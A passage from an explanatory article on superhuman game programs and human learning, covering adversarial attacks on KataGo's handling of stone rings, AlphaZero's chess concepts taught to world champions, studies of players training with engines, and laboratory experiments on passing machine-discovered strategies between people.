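| KataGo, May 2023 | 5 months of training on rings | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 1 year of training on rings | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 17 months of training on rings | 75% | 56% |
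| Retrained KataGo | 9 rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer program | Different kind of network | – | 78% |

The adversaries differed too, so the rise from 47% to 75% does not mean that the training made KataGo worse. But none of the repairs withstood attack. Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness, unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. An adversary exploiting it won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, though it won less often when KataGo searched more.

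The nine rounds of training did make attacks harder. The retrained program lost only a few percent of its games against adversaries it had already faced. A new adversary using less than 5% as much computing beat it 81% of the time at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

This protection made KataGo weaker in ordinary play, where the original version beat the retrained one in 66% of games. Anyone who chose between the two based on that result would pick the original, which is easier to exploit.

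Training on some rings protects poorly against others because rings differ in many ways, even though they all look like much the same problem to a human. A participant in an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, lists some of the differences: size, the empty space enclosed, how firmly the stones connect, and whether the group inside could survive. The possible combinations are very numerous, and an adversary needs only one that the training missed.

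Newer work has reduced the risk without removing it. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two kinds of network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. On 24 games from the original adversary, this cut the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. The test used a known adversary, and the earlier repairs also did well against known adversaries before new ones beat them.

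Another proposal is to train a program against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested such methods in a two-player setting and found that they made programs harder to exploit, but an opponent trained against each finished program still learned to beat it more than half the time. No attack on KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks seems to have been published, so it is unclear how vulnerable the current version is.

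### What a high average does not show

KataGo's record shows that it plays better than any human on average, in the positions that usually arise, but not that each of its judgements is sound. If a program makes a fatal misjudgement in one ordinary game out of 500, its win rate falls by at most 0.2 percentage points, which nobody would notice. But an opponent who can bring about the same position in nine games out of ten will beat the program that often.

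Self-play is poorly suited to finding such errors. If a program wrongly counts rings as safe, it has no reason to attack one, and its opponent, a copy of itself, has no reason to defend one. The mistake rarely makes either of them lose, so training on the results does little to correct it. An idealised form of self-play would lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but Go has far too many positions for a real program to reach it.

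Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the flaw, now that a transformer has proved vulnerable too. It is probably not the only cause, because the ordinary network that Ju and colleagues used for comparison had learned from a million games between strong humans, and the attack probability against it was 70%. Humans, like self-play programs, seldom build rings, so a lack of rings in the training games would explain why both kinds of network are vulnerable.

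Testers can look for some errors without training an adversary. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gave language models pairs of chess positions that deserve the same evaluation. Every model often rated the two positions more than three pawns apart. For four of the changes tested, ranking the models by consistency instead of accuracy changed the top two places. Language models are not superhuman at chess, but the method resembles the one that exposed KataGo's trouble with closed rings. Comparing pairs works only when the tester already knows which positions are equivalent.

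Onlookers who thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake were relying only on a rule of thumb. But a player who says that KataGo's ring of stones is in danger can show the moves that capture it, and anyone can check those moves on the board.

Tseng and colleagues use this kind of comparison to define a standard called *human-robust*. A system meets it if there is no moment at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and deliberately and consistently do substantially better. None of the programs they tested met it. In their definition, an all-knowing observer decides when the person steps in. In real use there is no such observer, and KataGo's estimate of 99% doesn't show when to step in, so a person who defers to the program has to keep watching for mistakes.

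### When rarity is enough

Rings hardly ever occur in normal games, so the flaw matters little to a professional who studies openings with KataGo. KataGo came out in 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the flaw before they did. The flaw also matters little for the studies that used KataGo to grade millions of professional moves, because a few misjudged rings would barely change the averages.

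Rarity is enough if the dangerous situations arise by chance, about as often as they did in testing, and if the user can afford the occasional failure. (How to weigh a rare loss that would be very large is a separate problem.)

The rarity of a situation is not enough protection when somebody gains by making it arise. Pelrine made a position that most players never see come up in game after game. Wang and colleagues mention automated financial trading as a field where similar failures could have dire consequences, and traders have good reason to look for them. A flaw that is hard to find protects a system only temporarily. Training the ring adversary took the equivalent of six years on a single graphics processor, but Pelrine could then learn the method from its games.

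Heavy use can also make rare failures common, even when no opponent is trying to cause them. A system that makes a million decisions a day and errs in one out of a million will err about once a day, even though a particular user may never be affected.

Human experts also blunder. Shin lost his first game against KataGo after his chance of winning had briefly passed 99%, International Business Times reports. But another professional might well have avoided that mistake, whereas every copy of the same KataGo network evaluates the same rings of stones incorrectly.

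## Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to chess grandmasters

Kellin Pelrine could learn the ring attack from another program's games because the idea is simple once someone has seen it. Most of what makes a program strong is harder to extract. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess entirely through self-play, and in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many human chess concepts had emerged in its network during training. In a later project, researchers looked for ideas in the network that human players lack and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

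The researchers, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, released a preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, in October 2023. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues published the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in *PNAS* in 2025.

### A concept as a direction in the network

AlphaZero's network processes a chess position in layers, and each layer turns it into a list of numbers called *activations*. Layer 19, one of the two layers Schut and colleagues searched, has 16,384 activations. They represent a concept as a direction in the space of these activations, which in practice is a list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

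To find the direction for a familiar concept, such as control of the centre, a researcher can collect positions that show it. The team did this only to check that their method worked. For concepts that nobody has named there are no labelled examples, so they used AlphaZero's tree search instead. From a given position, they took the continuation that AlphaZero chose and one that it rated worse. They then looked for a direction that scores higher along the chosen continuation at every step:

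minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every *t* ≤ *T*

- *v* is the list of weights that represents the concept.
- *z*⁺ₜ is the list of activations after *t* moves of the chosen continuation, and *z*⁻ₜ is the same for the worse one.
- The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.
- *T* is the length of the continuation in moves.
- ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the weights, ignoring minus signs. Keeping it small pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, so that the concept depends on few activations.

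Suppose a layer had only three activations, which were 2, 5 and 1 after the chosen move and 3, 1 and 1 after the worse one. The weights 0, 1 and 0 give scores of 5 and 1, so they satisfy the inequality while using a single activation. (Read literally, the formula also allows a list made up entirely of zeros, which has the smallest possible sum and means nothing. A working version has to exclude it, for instance by requiring a minimum gap between the two scores.)

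The problem is convex, so a computer can reliably find the best answer rather than one that is only better than similar answers. But a single pair of continuations leaves many directions possible, so the team added worse continuations that branch off one move later, two moves later and so on, each of which rules out more directions. They also reversed the inequality to allow for plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. If AlphaZero rated two continuations about equally, they ignored the pair, because the choice between them might be arbitrary.

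This method assumes that one direction can capture an idea and that each plan is based on one idea. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that either assumption could fail, in which case the search would miss the idea or combine several into one.

### Can another network learn it, and is it new?

The search produces a large number of directions. Many of them represent ideas that people already have, and others fit one position and no other. The first filter keeps a direction only if another network can learn from it:

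1. The team finds positions where the direction scores higher along AlphaZero's chosen continuation than along a worse one. These are the concept's *prototypes*.
2. They choose a student, which is a snapshot of AlphaZero from earlier in its training. It must agree with the finished program about the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
3. They train the student on some of the prototypes, adjusting the probabilities it gives to each move towards those of the finished program.
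4. They test it on prototypes that were not part of its training.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. A small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that would otherwise have required 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The second filter is for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions it takes to describe each set. At layer 19, AlphaZero's games needed 8,269 and the grandmasters' games 7,857, a difference of about 5%. They then tried to rebuild each concept from a limited number of the directions found in human games, and again from the same number found in AlphaZero's games:

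novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

For example, if the human directions leave an error of 0.30 and AlphaZero's leave 0.25, the novelty score is 0.05. A concept passed only if this score stayed above zero no matter how many directions the team used. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

A concept counts as "novel" here based only on human games as AlphaZero's network represents them, so it may be an idea that grandmasters know but seldom play. The network also learned from AlphaZero's own games, so it may represent those in finer detail than human games, regardless of the ideas in them. A concept that passes the novelty filter is a good candidate for something people don't know, but world champions' failure to find the moves is stronger evidence.

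### Bishop to g5

In one puzzle, White is about to play the ninth move. The grandmaster chose 9.Be3, moving a bishop to e3, a natural move that brings a piece into play and helps control the centre. AlphaZero instead plays 9.Bg5, which sends the same bishop two squares further, where Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3.

White loses no time by doing this, although it looks wasteful, because Black has also spent a move. The position is the same as after the grandmaster's choice, with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

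The difference matters a few moves later. In AlphaZero's main line, Black castles, the players exchange pieces in the centre, and White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Chess players usually count a queen as nine points and a knight and bishop together as six, so beginners learn to avoid this trade. White gets no immediate attack and continues bringing out pieces. According to Schut and colleagues, White stands better if Black's pawn is on h6, because the king is then exposed, but has a losing position if the pawn is still on h7.

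Black could answer 9.Bg5 differently, so the queen sacrifice isn't forced. Still, the example shows something AlphaZero found that a world champion missed. Provoking a weakness and giving up a queen are both old ideas, but it is unusual to see at move 9 that one small pawn move will make a queen sacrifice sound at move 13.

A second puzzle for the same concept seems to have little to do with the first. White makes a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2, which prepares to give up a pawn directly in front of White's own king. The grandmaster missed this too, and after seeing the solution called the pawn advance "not natural." Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept uses tactical threats for long-term and preventive purposes, often by improving where the pieces stand. But they warn that this description may not capture it fully and that it may be unclear what the two positions have in common. They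 also looked for links between the concept and named chess ideas, and found that it was connected with gaining space and recapturing material, both of which are broad ideas in chess.

### Four world champions

The researchers don't name the four grandmasters, who were all current or former world champions. In the first phase, each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described any concept in words, so they had to work out the ideas from the examples.

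Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but that total seems to count the first-phase puzzles again in the second phase, so about 24 to 32 were distinct. An answer was scored as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's moves | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
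| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

These counts come from the journal version. The preprint reports percentages and gives the fourth grandmaster 44% after the study phase, which would be 7 of 16. *PNAS* prints 7 of 15 but still lists his gain as 6 percentage points, although 7 of 15 would make it 9. Either way, he solved one more puzzle than before.

Together, the four grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2.

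Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The standard error, a measure of how much an average could vary by chance, looks too small. If eight concepts rose and two fell by whole numbers of puzzles, for a total gain of 11, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero instead of seven. A gain of that size is still unlikely to be pure luck, but this calculation treats the results for the 13 concepts as independent when they come from only four people.

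#### What could explain the gain

The puzzles in the third phase may have been easier. Puzzles were randomly assigned to come before or after the teaching, so there was no systematic bias, but with only 12 in each set, chance can make a real difference. The first grandmaster, who accounts for 5 of the 11 extra solutions, solved none before the teaching, so that score could not have fallen.

The grandmasters may also have learned something more general than the concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's answers, a strong player knows that the obvious move is often wrong. If he is choosing between three plausible moves, ruling out the most natural one raises his chance of guessing correctly from 33% to 50%, which is nearly as large as the improvement the four players made. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves,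 but think this is less likely with people who search for such moves all the time. They may be right, but the players missed three-quarters of these moves in the first phase.

A control group could have shown whether the grandmasters improved because of the particular concepts they studied. Its members would have studied AlphaZero's answers to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test. If they had improved as much as the others, the particular concepts would not have been the reason. The researchers ran this kind of comparison with the student network, which learned more from a concept's prototypes than from random positions. But training on a concept also improved the network's moves in random positions, so part of what it learned was general.

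Matching AlphaZero is also an imperfect measure of good play. Many chess positions have several moves that are about equally good, and a grandmaster who found a different strong move got no credit for it. The choice of positions may have made this worse. To find difficult ideas, the team picked positions where two versions of AlphaZero's network preferred different moves. The versions were only 75 Elo points apart, a gap at which the weaker player should score about 39% of the points. A human who shares the weaker version's initial preference has therefore not necessarily blundered.

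The study also did not follow the grandmasters afterwards, so nobody knows whether they still recognised the concepts a month later, used them in a tournament or won more games.

The *PNAS* version says the result "should only be seen as a proof of concept", and the abstract on the Oxford group's website calls the experiment a "preliminary human study." The researchers have published the puzzles, so others can check the solutions with a different engine. They have not released AlphaZero's code or games, which are proprietary, or the grandmasters' individual answers, which they withhold for privacy.

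Despite those limits, the study tests learning more directly than the research on Go professionals does. The players faced new positions without a computer, and memorised sequences could not have helped them much. It is reasonable to think they picked up something from AlphaZero, but the evidence is too thin to say whether they acquired 13 separate concepts or a general feel for how AlphaZero plays.

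### Explaining the ideas

The grandmasters learned from examples without explanations because the team had no better way to communicate the concepts. Showing only AlphaZero's moves avoids the risk of a fluent but wrong explanation, though players must then guess which feature of the position matters. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it would reply. Go professionals began to improve only once they could test moves on an engine.

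Other researchers try to express strategies in a readable form from the start. In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) write chess tactics as rules of logic. A fork, for example, is a move that lets one piece attack two enemy pieces at once. Its rule has four conditions: a piece moves to a square, it attacks a second square from there, it also attacks a third, and the second and third squares are different. A player can read such a rule, disagree with it and apply it to any position.

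Their program learned rules from 1,297 moves that beginners had played online, and the rules imitated beginners better than random moves did. This doesn't show that such rules could describe ideas a world champion misses, and the researchers have not yet tested whether the rules help people play better. A fork is also unusually easy to express as a rule because it depends on only a few pieces. The value of 9.Bg5 depends on most of the board and on a calculation several moves deep, so a rule that included all of it might be as hard to use as the list of weights.

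### What ordinary players gain from chess computers

Few people will ever get puzzles directly from DeepMind's researchers. But ordinary players have learned from chess computers for almost fifty years by playing against them and, more recently, by using them to find mistakes in their own games.

Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, studied the first of these with data on more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games. An earlier working paper, which used a larger sample, explains the design. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but reached players in the Soviet Union only after the Iron Curtain fell in 1989. Western players pulled ahead after 1977 and Soviet players caught up after 1989, as expected if the computers helped.

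The end of the Soviet Union changed much else in the lives of its chess players, so the timing of their improvement alone would not be convincing evidence that training with computers caused it. But early chess computers were more useful as opponents when the human played White, so players who trained with them should have improved more with White than with Black. They did, and political or economic changes are unlikely to explain that difference.

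The computers helped only players who were weaker than the machines of the time. Players with few chess events nearby gained most, and people with access to a computer entered fewer tournaments. Gaessler and Piezunka conclude that the computers substituted for scarce human training partners. On this account, the early machines had little to do with discovering strategies. Amateurs benefited from playing a somewhat stronger opponent, and a local club player could have served the same purpose.

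Computers were an imperfect substitute for human training partners because they play at a steady level, while the people a player faces in tournaments lose concentration and make sudden blunders. Players who had access to computers were worse at punishing a human opponent's blunders, apparently because they had less practice at it. In *How AI Can Improve Human Performance*, published in INSEAD Knowledge, the researchers recommend combining machine training with human partners.

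#### Asking the engine about a game

Online chess sites let players analyse their finished games with an engine far stronger than any human. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, followed 52,000 players on one large platform. Players were far more likely to request this analysis after a success than after a failure, even though analysing failures improved later results and analysing successes worsened them.

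One possible reason is that an engine's report on a win gives a player less to correct and may lead them to trust habits that worked only because the opponent was weak. But players chose which games to analyse, and those who review a painful defeat may be more determined in other ways, so the analysis might not explain the whole difference.

Stronger players asked for feedback more often, were much more willing to ask after a failure, and gained more from the feedback. As a result, access to the engine widened the gap between strong and weak players, whereas chess computers had narrowed it in the earlier study.

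The two findings are compatible if the machines helped players in different ways. A chess computer replies to every move, whether or not the player knows what he needs to learn. Feedback on a finished game helps only if he picks a useful game to analyse and can work out why the engine ranks another move higher. Online players also have plenty of opponents, so they no longer need the games that the computers of the 1970s provided.

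By this standard, the four grandmasters had nearly ideal conditions. They were among the most skilled players, they saw AlphaZero's answers to 52 puzzles, 39 of which they had failed, and the researchers had chosen what they should study. An amateur who browses AlphaZero's games, or checks the engine's evaluation of a game he has just won, has none of these advantages and will probably learn less.

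Riedl and Bogert also found that engine feedback made players' choices more alike. In *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024), another version of the study, they calculated how evenly the platform's players spread their games over the possible openings each day. Their measure is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is high when many openings are about equally popular and falls when a few account for most games.

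They then compared this figure just before and just after 42 major updates to the platform. Some updates changed the feedback feature and others did not, so the second group shows how much an update alone affects variety. Access to feedback reduced variety. This comparison makes the chess result better evidence that engines themselves narrow the range of play than the Go corner patterns are. However, it covers only the period around each update, so it can't show whether the lost variety returns, as it seems to have done among Go opening moves.

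## Experiments that give people a counterintuitive strategy

Studies of Go and chess players mostly follow people who decided for themselves whether to train with an engine. In a laboratory, researchers can decide who sees a machine's strategy, hide where it came from and watch whether people pass it on. But to get this control, they use simple tasks and players who are beginners.

### An improvement that faded

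In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022) asked 177 people to find routes through networks of six locations. Players could move from each location to two others, and each move won or lost a fixed number of points (+140, +20, −20 or −100). They could see the whole network and had 15 seconds to enter the eight moves they thought would earn the most.

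Earlier research had found that people tend to stop considering a route once it involves a large loss. A formula describes how such a player values a move:

value of a move = its points + (1 − γ) × value of the best continuation

Here γ is the share of the value of later moves that the player ignores. The researchers used a pilot study to estimate γ at 0.45 after a loss of 100 and 0.20 after any other move. Suppose one route starts with −100 and continues with moves worth 280, for a total of 180. Another starts with +20 and continues with moves worth 140, for a total of 160. The player values the first at −100 + 0.55 × 280 = 54 and the second at 20 + 0.80 × 140 = 132, and so takes the second route even though its total is lower.

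The researchers gave an algorithm the opposite bias, with γ at 0.05 after a large loss and 0.50 otherwise. It valued the same two routes at 166 and 90. They also tuned it to score about as well as a typical person, so it differed from the human players but was not superhuman.

Players formed chains of eight. Each watched an animation of the previous player's route and then entered their own on the same network. In half of the 1,600 chains, the algorithm took the second position. Nobody knew whether they were watching a person or a program.

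On networks where the human bias hurts performance, the person right after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than the person in the same position in an all-human chain. The next person scored about 13 points more, a difference that could be due to chance, and the advantage was gone after that. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's project page, *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution*, describes the effect as "short-lived."

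Players disliked the look of the strategy, whoever had used it. When two routes had the same score, they copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm's route than from a human's, and they also copied less from human routes that contained large losses. Distrust of machines can't explain this, because the players didn't know which routes came from an algorithm.

### Early losses, larger gains

A later experiment had a different outcome. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,155 people on larger networks, with 12 points and ten moves. This time players saw only the links leading out of their current point.

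A small network shows the problem:

- Links run both ways between A and B, and each move along them earns 200 points.
- A and B each have a link to C that costs 50. The only way on from C is to D, and from D to E, for another 50 each time.
- Links run both ways between E and F, and each move along them earns 400.

A player starting at A sees a gain of 200 and a loss of 50, and nothing reveals the 400s further on. These are the running totals for going back and forth between A and B, and for taking the three losses first:

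| Moves made | Avoiding losses | Taking losses first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | −50 |
| 3 | 600 | −150 |
| 6 | 1,200 | 1,050 |
| 7 | 1,400 | 1,450 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 2,650 |

The final totals are also the most each strategy could earn in the real experiment. With *n* moves left, taking the losses earns 400(*n* − 3) − 150 points and avoiding them earns 200*n*, so the losses are worth taking only if at least seven moves remain.

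The machine players used deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a neural network estimates the long-run value of each move, meaning the points from that move plus the value of the best move after it. At first the program moved at random. After it found the 400-point links, its estimates rose for the losing move just before them, then for the losing move before that, until even the first loss had a higher estimated value than a gain of 200. Like the people, the program was shown only the next links, but in about five minutes it could practise on 1,000 networks, while people got through six.

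The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three players in the first generation were machines, and all players in later generations were human.

From the second generation on, each player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. For each of four networks, the learner watched that player's moves, repeated them, tried the network alone and compared the results. The learner then solved four new networks as a demonstration for the next generation. Players knew that some demonstrators might be machines, but not which ones. No one met the same network twice, so memorising a route did not help.

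#### What people kept

In the all-human populations, one person out of 600 discovered the strategy, and four others then learned it. In the mixed populations, 90% of the second generation chose to learn from a machine, and at least one person in each population learned to take the losses. Nine of these 15 populations kept the strategy to the end.

"Kept" is a lenient word here. A population qualified if the best player in each generation averaged more than 2,000 points, which is impossible without the strategy, so one person in eight was enough. Average scores give a fuller picture. The model estimates in the preprint, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, imply these points per network:

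| | Second generation | Fifth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed populations | 1,890 | 1,810 |
| All-human populations | 1,480 | 1,590 |

The mixed populations' advantage over the all-human ones shrank from about 405 points to about 229. More than half of the drop came from improvement in the all-human populations, including the one that had found the strategy by then, and the rest came from decline in the mixed populations.

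The researchers also asked players to describe their approach in writing, and did not show these descriptions to the next generation. In the mixed populations, 30% to 50% of each later generation described accepting losses on purpose. Hardly any had described this before watching a demonstrator. One participant who avoided losses wrote that "Picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all."

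In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026), Thomas Eisenmann, one of the lead researchers, contrasts the result with the worry that AI makes people more dependent. The experiment gives this contrast some support, because people in the fifth generation still benefited even though the machines were gone after the first.

The players learned more than a fixed series of moves, since they used the strategy unaided on new networks and many could describe it. But a player could succeed by following the rule "take every loss you see" without knowing why it worked. The researchers had removed the roughly 9% of networks on which that rule did worse than always taking the biggest immediate gain, and every game lasted ten moves. A six-move game would have shown who understood the strategy, because in the small network above, taking the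 losses would then earn 1,050 points and avoiding them would earn 1,200.

### Three conditions for a lasting change

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues propose that a machine's discovery will permanently change human practice only if people would rarely find it on their own, can learn it and pass it on, and can see that it works better. Their example of a machine whose discoveries people use but haven't learned is AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes. Its predictions are extremely good, but scientists have not yet gained new intuitions from them.

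The experiment varied only whether machines were present, so it can't show that each condition is necessary. The pilot studies give some evidence on the first two. When players could see the whole network, a few found the strategy by working backwards from the large rewards, so a machine could have added little. In other versions, people couldn't use the strategy even after seeing it. In one early pilot, only four of ten participants managed it even with explicit instructions. Versions that required an exact number of losses were also too hard to learn in the time available.

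Finding a task that was hard enough to solve and easy enough to teach took ten rounds of pilots. The strategy's survival in nine of 15 populations therefore shows that people can preserve what a machine discovers, but it does not show how many real discoveries fall into this narrow range.

#### What the simulation adds

A computer simulation let the researchers vary the difficulty far more widely than they could with paid participants. It ran for 20 generations of 20 simulated agents. "Human" agents made ten attempts each to find a strategy and spent only 1% of them on the unattractive option that turned out best. "Machine" agents made between 1,000 and 100,000 attempts each and could divide them evenly across the options.

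If an attempt at the better strategy succeeds one time in 1,000, a human agent has a chance of about 10 × 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000, of finding it. An unbiased machine with 1,000 attempts has a 39% chance, and with 100,000 it is almost certain to succeed. Adding five such machines to the first generation let the human agents adopt strategies they would otherwise almost never have found. But strategies still died out if they were hard to pass on, if agents paid too little attention to each other's scores, or if luck affected the scores too much.

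An older simulation in the preprint tested what happens when learners choose their models at random. The machines' discovery then disappeared almost completely.

A simple calculation shows why it matters that learners choose their model by score. Three of the eight players in the first generation are machines, and each learner sees five of the eight. This means 55 in 56 learners will see at least one machine, and those who choose by score will pick one. If nine out of ten attempts to learn succeed, about 88% of the second generation will know the strategy, and the share will stay near 90% from then on. With random choice, only three in eight learners get a machine as their model, so 34% learn the strategy. Random choice does nothing to offset later failures, so the share falls to about 25% by the fifth generation. In populations of only eight, the strategy can easily die out by chance.

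In the published simulation, though, agents always use the better strategy once they have acquired it. This leaves out an obstacle from the 2022 experiment, where many people saw a better route and didn't copy it.

That experiment differed from the later one in several other ways. Players had one predecessor and no choice of whom to copy. They saw each solution once, in a 15-second animation, and got no guided practice. The algorithm was only about as good as they were, so the benefit of imitating it was small. Any of these differences could explain why the algorithm's influence faded, but because the researchers changed them all together, we can't tell which mattered most.

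### A precedent without machines

Choosing whom to learn from matters even when no machines are involved. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022), Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues gave 3,450 people six pictures with a hidden order. Players compared two pictures at a time, and the pair swapped places if it was in the wrong order. They earned more if they needed fewer comparisons.

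Two methods became common. In *selection sort*, the player compares the first position with each of the other five, then the second with each of the remaining four, and so on. This always takes 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 comparisons. In *gnome sort*, the player compares neighbours, follows a misplaced picture back until it no longer swaps, and then returns to where the sweep began. This can take as few as five comparisons, but each step depends on the previous result, so the method is harder to describe and remember.

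Over 12 generations, gnome sort, the more effective method, came to dominate eight of the ten populations in which learners could see the scores of the people they could learn from. Selection sort, which was less effective but easier to pass on, won in nine of the ten populations where learners couldn't see those scores.

Gnome sort was hard to learn, and about 65% of the people who learned from a high scorer did not become high scorers themselves. Showing people the scores compensated for this, because more of them then chose to learn from the few who had mastered it.

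Of the 150 participants who worked without a model, 20 found gnome sort on their own. In the network experiment, none of the 195 people in the first generation found the best strategy, which is why machines could make such a difference there.

### A one-line tip for running a kitchen

People learn slowly from watching a machine play. In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2021), Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri tried to sum up a machine's advantage in a single sentence.

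Participants managed a virtual kitchen that had to produce four burgers in as few time steps as possible. Workers must chop, cook and plate the meat for each burger, in that order. The chef is quick at chopping and cooking but slow at plating, the server is the reverse, and the sous-chef is average at everything. When a worker is idle, the participant must decide whether to assign a task the worker does slowly or wait for one that suits the worker better.

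In the harder version, the chef leaves after two rounds, and the participant plays four more rounds with the other two workers. The researchers found a tip for this situation in four steps:

1. They recorded the decisions of 172 people who played without tips.
2. They used Q-learning to calculate how well an ideal player could still do after each possible decision.
3. They took a list of simple rules of the form "if this is the situation, do that." For each rule, they went through the recorded games and replaced the player's decision wherever the rule applied.
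4. They chose the rule that improved the expected results most.

In symbols, they looked for the rule ρ that maximises the average over recorded games of

Σₜ *Q*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ ⊕ ρ)

where *s*ₜ is the situation at time *t* and *a*ₜ is what the player did. The expression *a*ₜ ⊕ ρ stands for the rule's action where the rule applies and the player's own action everywhere else. *Q* is the total reward the player can expect after that action if all later decisions are perfect.

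Suppose one rule would change one decision per game and save three steps, while another would change five decisions and save a fifth of a step on each, or one step in total. The method chooses the first rule because it saves more steps, even though the second corrects more departures from ideal play.

The calculation assumes that a tip hardly changes the situations a player faces later. This can't be exactly true, because a worker who is cooking isn't free for the next task, but Bastani and colleagues report that the situations changed little in practice.

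#### Better than the players' own advice

The researchers compared their tip with two others. One was the tip that experienced players chose most often from a list of 13 or 14. The other came from a simpler program that tried to match the ideal player's most frequent actions, whether or not they mattered. In the harder version, 1,011 new participants received one of the three tips or none:

| Tip | Where it came from | Perfect play in the last round |
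|---|---|---|
| "Server should cook twice" | The algorithm | 19% |
| "Server should cook once" | Experienced players | Under 1% |
| "Sous-chef should plate twice" | The simpler program | Under 1% |
| None | – | Under 1% |

People with the algorithm's tip finished the last round in an average of 37.1 steps, when the minimum was 34. They did as well in their first round without the chef as people without a tip did in their fourth. The simpler program's tip was worse than no tip, probably because it was about the end of the game, when it was too late to save much time.

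The experienced players had the algorithm's tip on their list but preferred another. They had noticed that the server should do some cooking, but not how much. In the easier version, which kept the chef, their favourite tip was "Strategically leave some workers idle," which is true but leaves out which workers and when. By the end, 35% of participants given the algorithm's tip for that version were playing perfectly, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups.

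#### Who follows a tip that looks wrong

Participants followed the experienced players' tip more often than the algorithm's, especially after the chef had left. Again, they didn't know where the tips came from. The server cooks very slowly, and participants had just spent two rounds learning never to have him cook. Having him cook twice frees the sous-chef for other work later in the game, but that benefit is easy to miss when deciding.

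Compliance with every tip rose from round to round. Playing repeatedly gave people a chance to see how a tip helped, and Bastani and colleagues report that participants also found improvements that the tip did not mention. A one-sentence tip could correct the most damaging mistake, but players had to work out the rest of the plan themselves, and four out of five people who saw the best tip never reached perfect play.

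The tip is also very narrow. "Twice" is right for four burgers and these two workers, but someone who only copies it won't know what to do with an order for ten.

### Tutors that teach people to plan

Another approach is to change the numbers people see. Lieder and colleagues (2019) used an algorithm to add bonus points to each option, so that a player who simply takes the largest immediate reward also does best in the long run (described in Brinkmann et al., 2022).

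In the small network above, a player at A with ten moves left can still earn 2,650 points. Taking the first loss keeps that total possible, while going to B to gain 200 points lowers it to 2,450. A display could show these effects as 0 for the loss and −200 for the apparent gain. The player no longer has to work out the later moves because the algorithm has already calculated them. Displays of this kind improved people's decisions, but following them is close to deferring to the algorithm. Brinkmann and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the benefits last once the aid is removed.

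In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) aimed for a lasting benefit. They used AI to work out how a person with limited time should plan, then built a tutor to teach that method. Participants planned a route by uncovering the rewards at different points, at a small cost for each look. The tutor gave feedback on where they looked, not just on the route they took. When immediate rewards are a poor guide to later ones, the best method is to inspect the possible final destinations first.

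Practice with the tutor helped more than conventional training did. The benefit carried over to a harder task and was still there when the researchers retested people later. The tutor teaches a way of finding answers that people can use in any problem with the same structure, whereas a kitchen tip gives the answer to one kind of problem. Outside the laboratory, people would still have to recognise which problems have that structure.

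### Distrust of the source

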